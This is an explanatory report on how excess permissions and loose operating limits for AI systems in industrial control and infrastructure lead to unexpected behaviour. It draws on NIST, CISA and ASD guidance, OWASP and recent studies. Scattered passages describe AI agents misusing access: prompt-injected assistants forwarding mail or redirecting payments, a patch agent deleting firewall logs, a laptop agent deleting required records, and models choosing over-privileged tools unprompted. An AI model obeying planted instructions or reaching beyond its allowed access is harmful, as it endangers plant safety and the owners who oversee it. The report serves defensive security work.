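# Excessive permissions and poorly defined operating limits as causes of unexpected AI behaviour in industrial and infrastructure systems

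## Industrial control systems and how AI is connected to them

Industrial control systems are the computers and instruments that run power stations, water works, refineries, factories and the heating of large buildings. The broader term operational technology (OT) covers all computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. Most control systems follow fixed rules written by engineers. For many years, plant owners have added statistical and machine-learning models to these systems to make forecasts and to spot machines that are about to fail. Some owners now let artificial intelligence (AI) advise on how the plant should run, or adjust it directly.

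An AI system connected to industrial controls can misbehave for many reasons, including two kinds of mistake by the people who set it up. They may grant it excess permissions, which are rights to read, change or run things that its task doesn't require. They may also define its operating parameters too loosely. These parameters are its goal, its limits, its conditions of use and its fallback for when something goes wrong. The amount of harm depends on which part of the control system the AI can access, so assessing it requires knowing how the parts fit together.

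### One control loop

An industrial control system might keep the water in a town's four-metre-deep supply tank near three metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, which here is three metres. It then works out how far to open the inlet valve and sends the valve that command. An operator monitors the process on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and can change the setpoint there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this kind of control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and reports that one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

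The PLC's calculation is often of a kind called proportional-integral-derivative control. Write e for the setpoint minus the measured level. Then

valve opening = K₁ × e + K₂ × ∫e dt + K₃ × de/dt

If the level drops to 2.8 metres, e is 0.2. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the shortfall, the second grows for as long as the shortfall lasts, and the third eases the valve back as the gap closes. An engineer picks the three constants, and a poor choice makes the level swing up and down instead of settling. The same program usually also contains simpler rules, such as one that shuts the valve whenever the level passes 3.8 metres.

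Real plants combine these loops. NIST describes nested loops, in which the result of one becomes the setpoint of another, and supervisory systems that check distant equipment every 5 or 60 seconds and send it new setpoints when needed. Some hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a danger limit.

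### The Purdue model, and where AI sits in it

Engineers describe the whole stack with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0, the machinery itself, to 5, the corporate network. The official guide *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places AI within these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the nine agencies published it on 3 December 2025. The guide is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model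 to choose and carry out actions through tools. The agencies state that the guide is voluntary, imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models and finding deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
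| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

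Predictive models mostly run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. CISA and its partners say "typically" and give no counts, so this describes only common practice at the end of 2025. It also covers only where the software runs. A language model on the corporate network can still reach the plant if it has a working account on a level 2 server.

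### Four ways of connecting AI

A useful way to classify AI systems is by what they can do to the process. An AI system may only read data, advise an operator, change setpoints, or change control logic. CISA and its partners discuss a maintenance system with read-only access, "passive" systems that make recommendations, "active" systems that directly influence control, and AI that updates control logic, though they don't set these out as a list.

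The mildest connection is read-only. For example, a model might monitor the vibration of the pump that fills the tank and flag a worn bearing. CISA and its partners describe a fictional system meant to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is that staff replace equipment too early. That wastes money but does not affect the process. Missing a fault would be worse than replacing equipment early, but hardly worse than having no prediction, unless staff had stopped inspecting the pump because they trusted the model.

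An AI that only advises an operator does not need permission to change control settings. The model might suggest raising the water level to 3.4 metres before the morning peak, but a person decides whether to enter the number and can catch an error before it affects the valve. How much protection this gives depends on the operator's judgement and on whether a busy operator can check the advice. CISA and its partners warn that language models can produce plausible but false data. An operator who acts on such data may create unsafe conditions or damage equipment.

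With permission to change setpoints, the same model sends 3.4 directly to the PLC, taking over the job of an outer loop. The PLC still runs its own calculation and shuts the valve at 3.8 metres, so a bad setpoint makes the tank run badly, but only within whatever limits the program contains. If the program has no limits because its author assumed that a trained operator would always choose the setpoint, nothing in the loop prevents a setpoint of five metres in a four-metre tank. The cause is then a loose limit rather than excess permission, because the AI was authorised to change the setpoint but nobody had specified an allowed range.

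Control logic is the program in the PLC. An AI that can rewrite it can remove any part of it, including the limits that contain a bad setpoint, such as the 3.8-metre cutoff. A model that commands the valve directly, with no conventional controller in between, belongs in the same category because it does the work of the control logic. CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell increasingly sophisticated devices with AI "for engineering and modifying control".

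The boundaries are less clear in practice. An account opened for reading may also have write rights, and the AI can run far from the plant. *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the notice for an October webcast by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, lists among its topics the risk from "cloud-connected AI systems with write-back access to control systems". The practice evidently exists, but the notice gives no figure for how common it is.

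### Why an error costs more than in an office

An office worker can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and can usually restore a deleted file from a backup, but no one can undo a tank overflow. According to NIST, the main concern in office computing is the confidentiality and integrity of data, whereas in operational technology (OT) human safety comes first and protection of the process second. Damage can also spread to other systems. NIST gives the example of a power company that loses the radio network behind its transmission controls. A large generator then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance may spread into a blackout that affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

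Control systems also have stricter timing requirements than a website, because a late command to a valve may be useless or harmful. AI systems may not meet these requirements, and CISA and its partners say this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. Developers of language models also usually build in some randomness, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output, while NIST notes that some OT systems require reliable, deterministic responses. A slow outer loop that adjusts a setpoint every few minutes can tolerate more delay than the loop that drives the valve, but it doesn't reduce the randomness.

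NIST puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office IT. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and don't have the spare memory or computing power to add them. A controller that doesn't check passwords will accept a command from any person or AI system that can reach it, regardless of the owner's written policy. NIST also wants access controls that don't hinder an operator responding to an emergency, which limits how far owners can restrict access.

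Staff often can't restart an industrial system to fix a problem, as they would in an office, because many industrial processes run continuously and owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead. The SANS Institute found that nearly one in five security incidents in industrial control systems took more than a month to remediate. It attributed the delay to the need to check the physical state of the plant's devices and process, and to coordinate with those responsible for safety, before the plant comes back. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on the institute's latest survey, of nearly 700 IT and security professionals. Some 72% said that incidents had led to downtime and 13% that an incident had affected safety, up from 8% a year before. The longest shutdown lasted a year. Only 15% were fully capable of running critical operations by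 hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could. The survey covered cyber incidents of every kind, most commonly stolen credentials and ransomware, so the figures don't measure how often AI goes wrong, but they give an idea of how serious the consequences can be when it does.

### A guide written for IT

These differences matter when reading the other official guide on the subject, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC published in May 2026. Six of the nine agencies behind the December guide wrote it: ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NSA, and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. It deals mainly with agents built on language models, and covers what they may access and how they can misuse that access in much more detail than the December guide. It too consists of recommendations, and its disclaimer describes the material as general in nature.

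ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote the guidance for critical infrastructure operators among others, but they describe its subject as the introduction of agentic AI "into IT environments". Their scenarios include separate agents for approving purchases, sorting customer support tickets and installing software patches. Applying the advice to a PLC is therefore an inference. Much of it probably still applies, since an account with too many rights is the same problem on a plant server as on an office one. Some of it needs adapting, though. For example, the agencies recommend that an agent prove its identity cryptographically before every privileged action. A 15-year-old controller without encryption can't check such a proof, so a newer device in front of it would have to.

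The December guide does not have this gap. The agencies are cautious in both documents about whether to use AI at all. NSA (2025), in its release announcing the December guide, told operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to keep agentic AI to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### How many plants use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, and the official American figures are low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of all businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, places manufacturing in the lower half of sectors. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), an analysis of the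 Census data by the vendor Digit Software, reports that 87% of US manufacturing facilities do not yet use AI.

That may overstate how rare AI is in large plants, because a small workshop counts as much as a car factory. Across the economy, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. But the Census question covers all business tasks, so a manufacturer that uses a chatbot for correspondence counts as a user even if no AI is connected to its machines.

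Surveys by companies that sell to industry give higher numbers, though not consistently. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) covers about 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, at firms with annual revenue above $100 million. It found that 20% described their use of AI in industrial operations as mature, 41% as broad deployment across several sites, 25% as early deployment and 14% as exploring or piloting. These answers total 100%, so the results include no firms that aren't interested in AI. In HiveMQ's *Accelerating Industrial AI in 2026*, only 7% said that AI was embedded in most of their core processes, and 36% were still running pilots. Both results could be true, since a firm may use AI at many sites but in few core processes. However, Cisco sells networks and its sample excludes smaller firms, so the 61% reporting mature or broad use is a poor guide to industry at large.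 For Europe, the OECD called adoption in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented", based on a literature review and interviews that ended in April 2025.

None of these surveys measures the share of plants in which AI can write to a controller, which would be a more important number for this report. The closest figures come from the consultancy Deloitte, whose manufacturing respondents reported using machine learning (42%), generative and agentic AI (40%) and "physical AI / closed-loop systems" (18%). Only the last category clearly suggests AI that acts on equipment, and it may well include robots that have little to do with setpoints. Parsec surveyed 1,200 manufacturing professionals and likewise found that adoption remains limited in real-time operational control. AI that only reads data and gives advice still seems to be the norm.

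That may not last, as 67% of HiveMQ's respondents named agentic AI and autonomous operations as a priority for 2026, and Cisco says that scaling AI means moving from workflows with a human in the loop to decisions between machines. Plans are well ahead of use, though, at least in plant security. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function.

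## Permissions: what an AI system can reach and change

What an AI model can do to a plant's water tank depends on the account it uses and what that account can reach, even if the owner connected the model "for reading only". A permission is a right, enforced by a computer system, to read, change or run something. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats each permission as a pair of an operation and a resource. For the tank, one pair would be "write" and "level setpoint". A grant is a decision to give one or more permissions, and a credential, such as a password or digital token, lets a program use them.

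A permission differs from an instruction in that it is enforced. An owner may tell a language model in its prompt never to touch the inlet valve, but if the model's account can write to the valve, the model still has the permission. The prompt only makes the model less likely to use it.

### Permission, capability, functionality and autonomy

A model's capability is what it can work out, and this may fall short of what it has permission to do. A model may be allowed to write to every register in a PLC without knowing which one starts the pump. *PLCBench* (2026) tests what AI agents can do once they have access to a PLC. The same pump command can be a named symbol on one controller and a numbered register on another, so the benchmark hides the mapping from the agent and measures effects on the process separately from messages to the PLC. Owners would be unwise to rely on a model's lack of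 such knowledge for protection, though. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen.

Functionality is the set of tools the system has. In a factory, these can come from the machines themselves, as *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains. An OPC UA server, which follows a communication standard for industrial automation, presents a device's data and functions as a tree of objects, variables and methods. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software, can then make each method available to an agent as a tool.

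An AI assistant may have a tool without the permission to use it. Glama's directory entry *ThinkPLC-MCP* describes a community-built connector whose tools let an AI assistant log in to a Siemens PLC, look up the account's permissions, read variables and write new values. The assistant has the write tool whichever account it uses, but the PLC should refuse the call if the account is read-only. In other cases, the account can write but the assistant's tools can only read. The write permission then goes unused until someone adds a tool that can write, or gives the assistant a general one, such as a command line, that can do almost anything the account allows.

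Autonomy is whether the system acts without approval. Two assistants may both have permission to change the tank's setpoint, but one sends 3.4 metres straight to the PLC while the other waits for an operator to confirm the change. If the assistant's own software enforces the confirmation, a bug can skip it, because the assistant's account can still change the setpoint without it. If the control server enforces it, the account cannot change the setpoint alone, so the approval is part of the permission.

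An accident needs functionality, permission and some autonomy, but hardly any capability. A wrong number in the right field is enough.

### OWASP's "excessive agency"

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, groups three of these properties under the name "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as a weakness that allows a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The root causes it lists are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

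The entry's examples come from office software. In the example of excessive functionality, a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. In the example of excessive permission, an extension meant to read a database connects through an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. In the example of excessive autonomy, an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

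OWASP also gives the example of a personal assistant that has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but whose extension can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. The developer could have prevented this in any of three ways: using an extension that only reads mail, giving the extension a read-only login to the mail service, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft.

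Any of the three would have stopped the attack, but they aren't equally reliable. A read-only extension protects the mailbox only if the assistant has no other tool that can use the same login. The "send" button works only if the user checks the message before pressing it. The mail service itself enforces the read-only login, so that limit holds even if the model and its tools misbehave. OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the requests, and not to let a language model decide whether an action is allowed.

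OWASP's definition applies whatever the cause of the model's error, such as a vague prompt, a weak model or an attacker. It implies that permissions don't cause the error and only determine how much damage it can do. That is mostly right for a conventional model that outputs one number every five minutes. But an agent that chooses among tools may choose a powerful one just because it is available, so its permissions may help cause the error.

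According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the August 2026 edition of OWASP's main list keeps the same three causes and moves excessive agency from sixth place to third. That ranking is mostly expert opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The list covers language-model applications in general, so its ranking does not measure the risk in a power station. OWASP (2025) also published a list for AI agents, in which "Tool Misuse" and "Identity & Privilege Abuse" are separate entries.

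### Measuring the excess

Let G be the permissions that an owner grants to an AI system directly. Let G\* be its effective permissions, meaning every action it can reach from G, including through inherited accounts, tools and other agents. Let N be the actions that its task needs. The excess permissions are then

E = G\* − N

that is, everything in G\* that is not in N.

To get from G to G\*, an engineer starts with the direct grants and adds whatever each one makes possible. If the system may run a script, the engineer adds everything the script's account can do; if it may send requests to another agent, the engineer adds everything that agent will do when asked. The engineer repeats this for each new item until there is nothing left to add. Parkinson and colleagues define a similar idea, effective authority, as all the operations that an agent can cause its surrounding system to perform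 at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach.

An AI assistant for a maintenance team might need to write work orders and read 200 data tags, the named values in which a control system stores measurements and settings. To save time, the plant runs the assistant under an engineer's account. That account can also load new control logic into three PLCs and change 40 setpoints on each.

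| Action | Needed (N) | Reachable (G\*) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data tags | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Write work orders | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change setpoints | 0 | 3 × 40 = 120 | 120 |
| Load new logic | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The excess permissions cover 120 setpoints and three logic downloads. The example leaves out that a real engineer's account would probably also have read access to far more than 200 tags.

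Reducing the count of 123 would not necessarily limit what the assistant can do. If the plant removed all 120 setpoint rights but left the three downloads, the excess would fall by almost 98%, but the assistant could still do everything it could do before, because new logic can overwrite any setpoint and drive outputs that have no setpoint. A full list of G\* would include all those actions, and "three downloads" is shorthand for them.

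Weighting permissions by their possible effects helps a little. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unneeded privilege security software leaves open to an agent. It weights each unneeded call by whether its effect can be undone and how far it reaches, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or their money. If a setpoint change counts as reversible but affecting others, its weight is 3, and the 120 setpoints total 360. If a logic download gets the top weight, the three total 81, which is 18% of the combined weight, compared with about 2% of the count. That is still low for the permissions that contain all the others. Sharma and colleagues built the scale for tasks such as online banking, and a plant would need its own.

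N also changes from task to task. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same agent can be legitimate for one task and over-privileged for another. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in collections called repositories. A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and they work on every repository open to that user. A narrower token would remove the excess, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task therefore gives the assistant more than it needs for each one. An assistant that reads vibration data for 51 weeks of the year and adjusts alarm limits in the remaining week would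 have the same problem.

Excess permissions on this scale seem to be normal in office and cloud computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The excess in industrial plants may be larger or smaller.

Permissions that an AI agent does not need may still do harm, because the agent may use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this from an experiment with 11 language models and 544 simulated tasks. For each task, the agent was offered three tools with lower privileges and three with higher, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, with no attacker involved. The highest rate was 64.9%, for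 the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures of low-privilege tools made models more likely to turn to powerful ones. Yang and colleagues had some of the low-privilege tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five cases, but turned to one in 13 cases after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Connection errors are common enough in old plant networks for this to matter. However, the tasks were simulations in fields such as business, databases and healthcare, and rates differed so much between models that they are a poor guide to newer ones.

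### How an AI system comes to hold too much

People often grant an AI system too much access because it is convenient. ASD's ACSC and its partners observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and give the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. In the maintenance example, the assistant uses the engineer's account because it already works with every system the assistant has to read, and a new account would take a week of requests. An agent can also keep access it no longer needs. OWASP describes an extension that developers tried out and then dropped, but which the agent can still call.

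An AI system can also gain permissions through a role, which is a bundle of rights that goes with a job. A system placed in the role of maintenance engineer receives every right that maintenance engineers need over a whole career at the plant. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for roles because nobody could set up a person's rights afresh for every task. The paper argues that companies no longer have to settle for roles with AI agents, because the agents' tasks arrive as text that a computer can read.

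According to Parkinson and colleagues, organisations review the underlying accounts and roles "periodically, if at all", and excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. An unused right to load PLC logic causes no error messages or complaints, so nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about software that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result, which may be out of date when the agent acts. In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets uses an outside scheduling component with broad access. An attacker takes over the component, and because the agent still relies on its cached approvals, it can call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Cached approvals could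 last much longer in a plant than in an office. If a server on a continuous process restarts twice a year, an approval from start-up can be six months old.

Agents may also gain permissions as they work. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating a phone through its screen systematically grant more than the task needs when they respond to permission pop-ups, even without manipulation by an attacker, though models differ considerably. Existing benchmarks would miss this because they measure whether an agent gets past the pop-up and finishes the task, not which permissions it grants. People aren't much stricter. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Perhaps most of those requests were reasonable, but a prompt that users nearly always approve is a weak barrier.

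Excessive permissions are harder to see in a chain of agents because they do not appear on any single account. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A. The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose a forecasting agent at a waterworks has read-only access and passes its recommended tank level to a scheduling agent, which writes the value to the PLC without checking it. The permission list shows the forecasting agent as read-only, but it can effectively change the setpoint.

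The last route requires no decision by the plant. An engineer installs an AI tool on a laptop to summarise logs or draft reports, and the tool runs in the engineer's logged-in session with the engineer's permissions. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) calls this "shadow AI access", meaning that an AI tool uses a person's legitimate permissions without formal oversight of the AI. In Cyolo's example, an engineer asks an agent to make his laptop faster. The agent deletes large files that look unused, but some of them are production records that the company must keep, stored on a shared drive that he reaches through a remote session.

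Cyolo sells access-control products, invented the example and gives no figure for how many engineers use such tools. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a trade press article, makes the same argument in largely the same words, so it isn't independent support. Still, the mechanism is ordinary, because a program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it. Tools for reaching a controller this way also exist. *TiaCommander* connects general AI assistants to TIA Portal, the Siemens software in which engineers configure and program PLCs. Its 19 tools offer 230 actions, including writing and deploying program blocks. Siemens' own engineering agent adds devices to a TIA Portal project, configures their connections and generates PLC tags. An owner who buys that agent at least knows about it and can choose which account it uses, whereas an engineer can install a community connector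 without telling anyone.

### The confused deputy

A program with more rights than the person using it creates a further problem, known since the 1980s as the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on the use of language features in STAT, a file in the same directory. To let it write to that file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

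The company's billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. A user who had learned its name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler's licence gave it that right, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy blames the overwrite on the compiler acting on authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He does not blame the output code, which was correct when it was written, or the lack of a check for the name BILL, since other sensitive files could turn up in the directory later. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between the two sources, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he calls capabilities. In his sense, which differs from a model's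 capability, a capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler such a reference to BILL, and had none.

The compiler's task required access only to STAT, but its licence covered all of SYSX, so its access to BILL was an excess permission. Narrowing the licence to STAT would have saved the billing file. However, a program with no excess permissions can still be a confused deputy, because a user could still have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics. Hardy notes in passing that STAT needs protection too.

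Language models are prone to following instructions planted in documents because requests, instructions and documents all reach them as text. In a banking example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the standing order for the rent. An attacker has planted text in the notice that asks the agent to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool and the same permission, and differ only in the details the agent fills in. Security software that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

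The May 2026 guide from ASD's ACSC and its partners applies Hardy's term to a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent uses its own rights to carry them out, changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

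The same guide describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies present this as a behaviour risk, but it also closely follows Hardy's pattern, because the agent could delete logs that the insider couldn't.

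The agencies label both scenarios as examples and name no organisation or date, so the scenarios illustrate how such a failure could happen but aren't evidence of how often it does. The remedies would differ. Installing patches doesn't require the right to delete firewall logs, so removing that right would end the problem. Approving purchases is the procurement agent's job, so it could still approve a fraudulent payment even if the organisation removed every permission it didn't need.

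### Where the definition strains

A system with read-only access can in practice control a setting if operators always follow its advice. For example, a model might recommend a tank level every morning, and the operator on duty might enter whatever it recommends for a year. The model would then have been setting the level all year, even though its permissions are harmless and E is empty.

G\* should include only actions that the owner could stop by withdrawing a right from the AI. If a script copies the AI's recommended setpoint into the PLC, withdrawing the script's access stops the change, so the setpoint belongs in G\*. If an operator types it in, the owner has no right to withdraw from the AI and can only change how the operator works, so the setpoint falls outside G\*. If G\* also included anything the AI can get a person to do, the concept would no longer be useful, because almost any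 adviser can reach almost anything through a trusting listener.

OWASP makes a similar distinction. It classes this kind of failure as "misinformation", its term for wrong output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or another agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place in 2026, and that it ranks among the top threats when OWASP counts incidents alone. A read-only connection therefore does not guarantee safety. In another invented case in *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a technician loses her connection to a remote engineering system after an update and asks an AI agent for help. The agent changes nothing itself but recommends removing the update. She removes it, which restores the connection but also reopens the serious security hole that the update had closed.

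A single writable setpoint that affects the whole plant poses the opposite problem for the definition. Suppose one boiler supplies steam to every line in a factory, and the AI's task is to adjust the steam pressure. The AI has only one permission and needs it, so E is again empty, but one bad value could stop every line at once. A weighted score doesn't help, because Sharma and colleagues give zero weight to any call the task needs, however much damage it could do.

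Their method suggests a sharper definition. They count a call as excess if it uses the right tool with a value the task doesn't need. In that sense, if the factory never needs a pressure outside 7 to 9 bar, the right to set 14 bar would be excess. The formula allows this if the owner lists permissions by value as well as by tag. But an account's write access usually covers a whole tag, and the control program usually limits the values, so it is more practical to count permissions by tag and treat the range as an operating limit. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an AI agent on a working air-handling plant where one piece of software enforces both. It checks whether the tag in each command is on an approved list, then whether the value is in range, and then how large the change is and how soon it follows the last one. The approved list defines the agent's permissions. The other checks are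 operating limits, and someone has to set their numbers using knowledge of the plant.

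## Operating parameters: goals, limits and conditions of use

Before an AI system runs part of a plant, its owner has to specify its operating parameters. A complete specification has eight parts, one of which is the range of values the system may send. The table shows all eight for an AI system that sends level setpoints to the town's four-metre water tank.

| Part | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
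| Goal | Lowest daily electricity cost for pumping |
| Limits on actions | Level setpoint between 2.5 and 3.5 metres |
| Limits on rates of change | At most 0.1 metres per change and 0.3 metres per hour |
| Limits on plant states | Measured level between 2 and 3.8 metres |
| Permitted modes | Normal running only, not refilling after cleaning |
| Data validity | Level reading less than a minute old; two sensors agree within 5 cm |
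| Time horizon | Costs and levels over the next 24 hours |
| Fallback | PLC returns to a setpoint of 3 metres and alerts the operator |

Limits on actions are much easier to enforce than limits on plant states. A program can compare a setpoint of 3.4 metres with the allowed range before sending it, but whether the level will stay below 3.8 metres depends on the valve and on how much water the town uses. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. In simplified form, its task was to

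minimise energy use, subject to x ≤ a ≤ y and c(s) ≤ u

Here a is the action, a set of 12 setpoints and equipment commands, and s is the series of sensor readings that follows. The function c extracts the relevant quantity from that series, such as the highest temperature, and x, y and u are the limits. The team could guarantee that the 59 constraints on actions were met, but for the 24 constraints on readings it relied on a model's predictions and accepted a few violations.

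A setpoint can also be within its range but impossible for the plant to reach. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that a plant cannot meet because its cooling is already at full power. Requesting more cooling then has no effect, and reducing production may be the better decision.

Limits on rates of change need to cover accumulated changes as well as single steps. On the air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep*, the safety software refused nine of the AI agent's 61 commands because they exceeded a limit on cumulative change, and only one because the step itself was too large. A limit on step size alone would probably have allowed those nine commands.

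The right limits depend on the plant's operating mode. Some cooling plants can switch off their compressors in cold weather and use outside air instead, and Luo and colleagues note that the available actions and the constraints then change. The US safety rule reproduced in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to write out the steps for seven operating phases, including initial start-up, temporary operations and the restart after an emergency shutdown. The rule covers only sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, but its list of phases would suit most plants.

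Different actions also need different time horizons. In the cooling experiments, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a decision to stop one had to allow for two hours of demand. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a controller that minimises electricity cost over a fixed number of future steps, within limits on pump flow and tank level. If such a controller planned six hours ahead, leaving more than the minimum in the tank at the end of the sixth hour would not lower its calculated cost, even if demand peaked in the seventh.

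### The operating envelope and the operational design domain

The limits on plant states together define the operating envelope, the set of states in which the owner allows operation. If the only limits were a tank level between 2 and 3.8 metres and an inlet pressure between 3 and 6 bar, the envelope would be a rectangle on a graph of level against pressure. Real envelopes have many more dimensions, and their edges are often not straight because one limit depends on another. In the cooling experiments, one temperature limit was a nested formula of minimums and maximums that combined several measurements with values the facility manager had chosen and might change.

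Engineers usually set a normal operating range inside a wider safe range. The town's tank might normally run between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, with a safe limit of 3.8 and an overflow at 4. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, plants may have to document hundreds of limits, and auditors commonly find that they have not stated operating limits and safe limits separately. An experienced operator can manage with only the safe limit because she knows to stay well below it. An optimiser given only that limit might run the tank at 3.79 metres whenever doing so saved money.

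Makers of automated vehicles use a related concept, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the vehicle standard SAE J3016, which defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, including geography, time of day, weather and traffic. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight, so the description of the domain has to include lighting. Developers must show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver.

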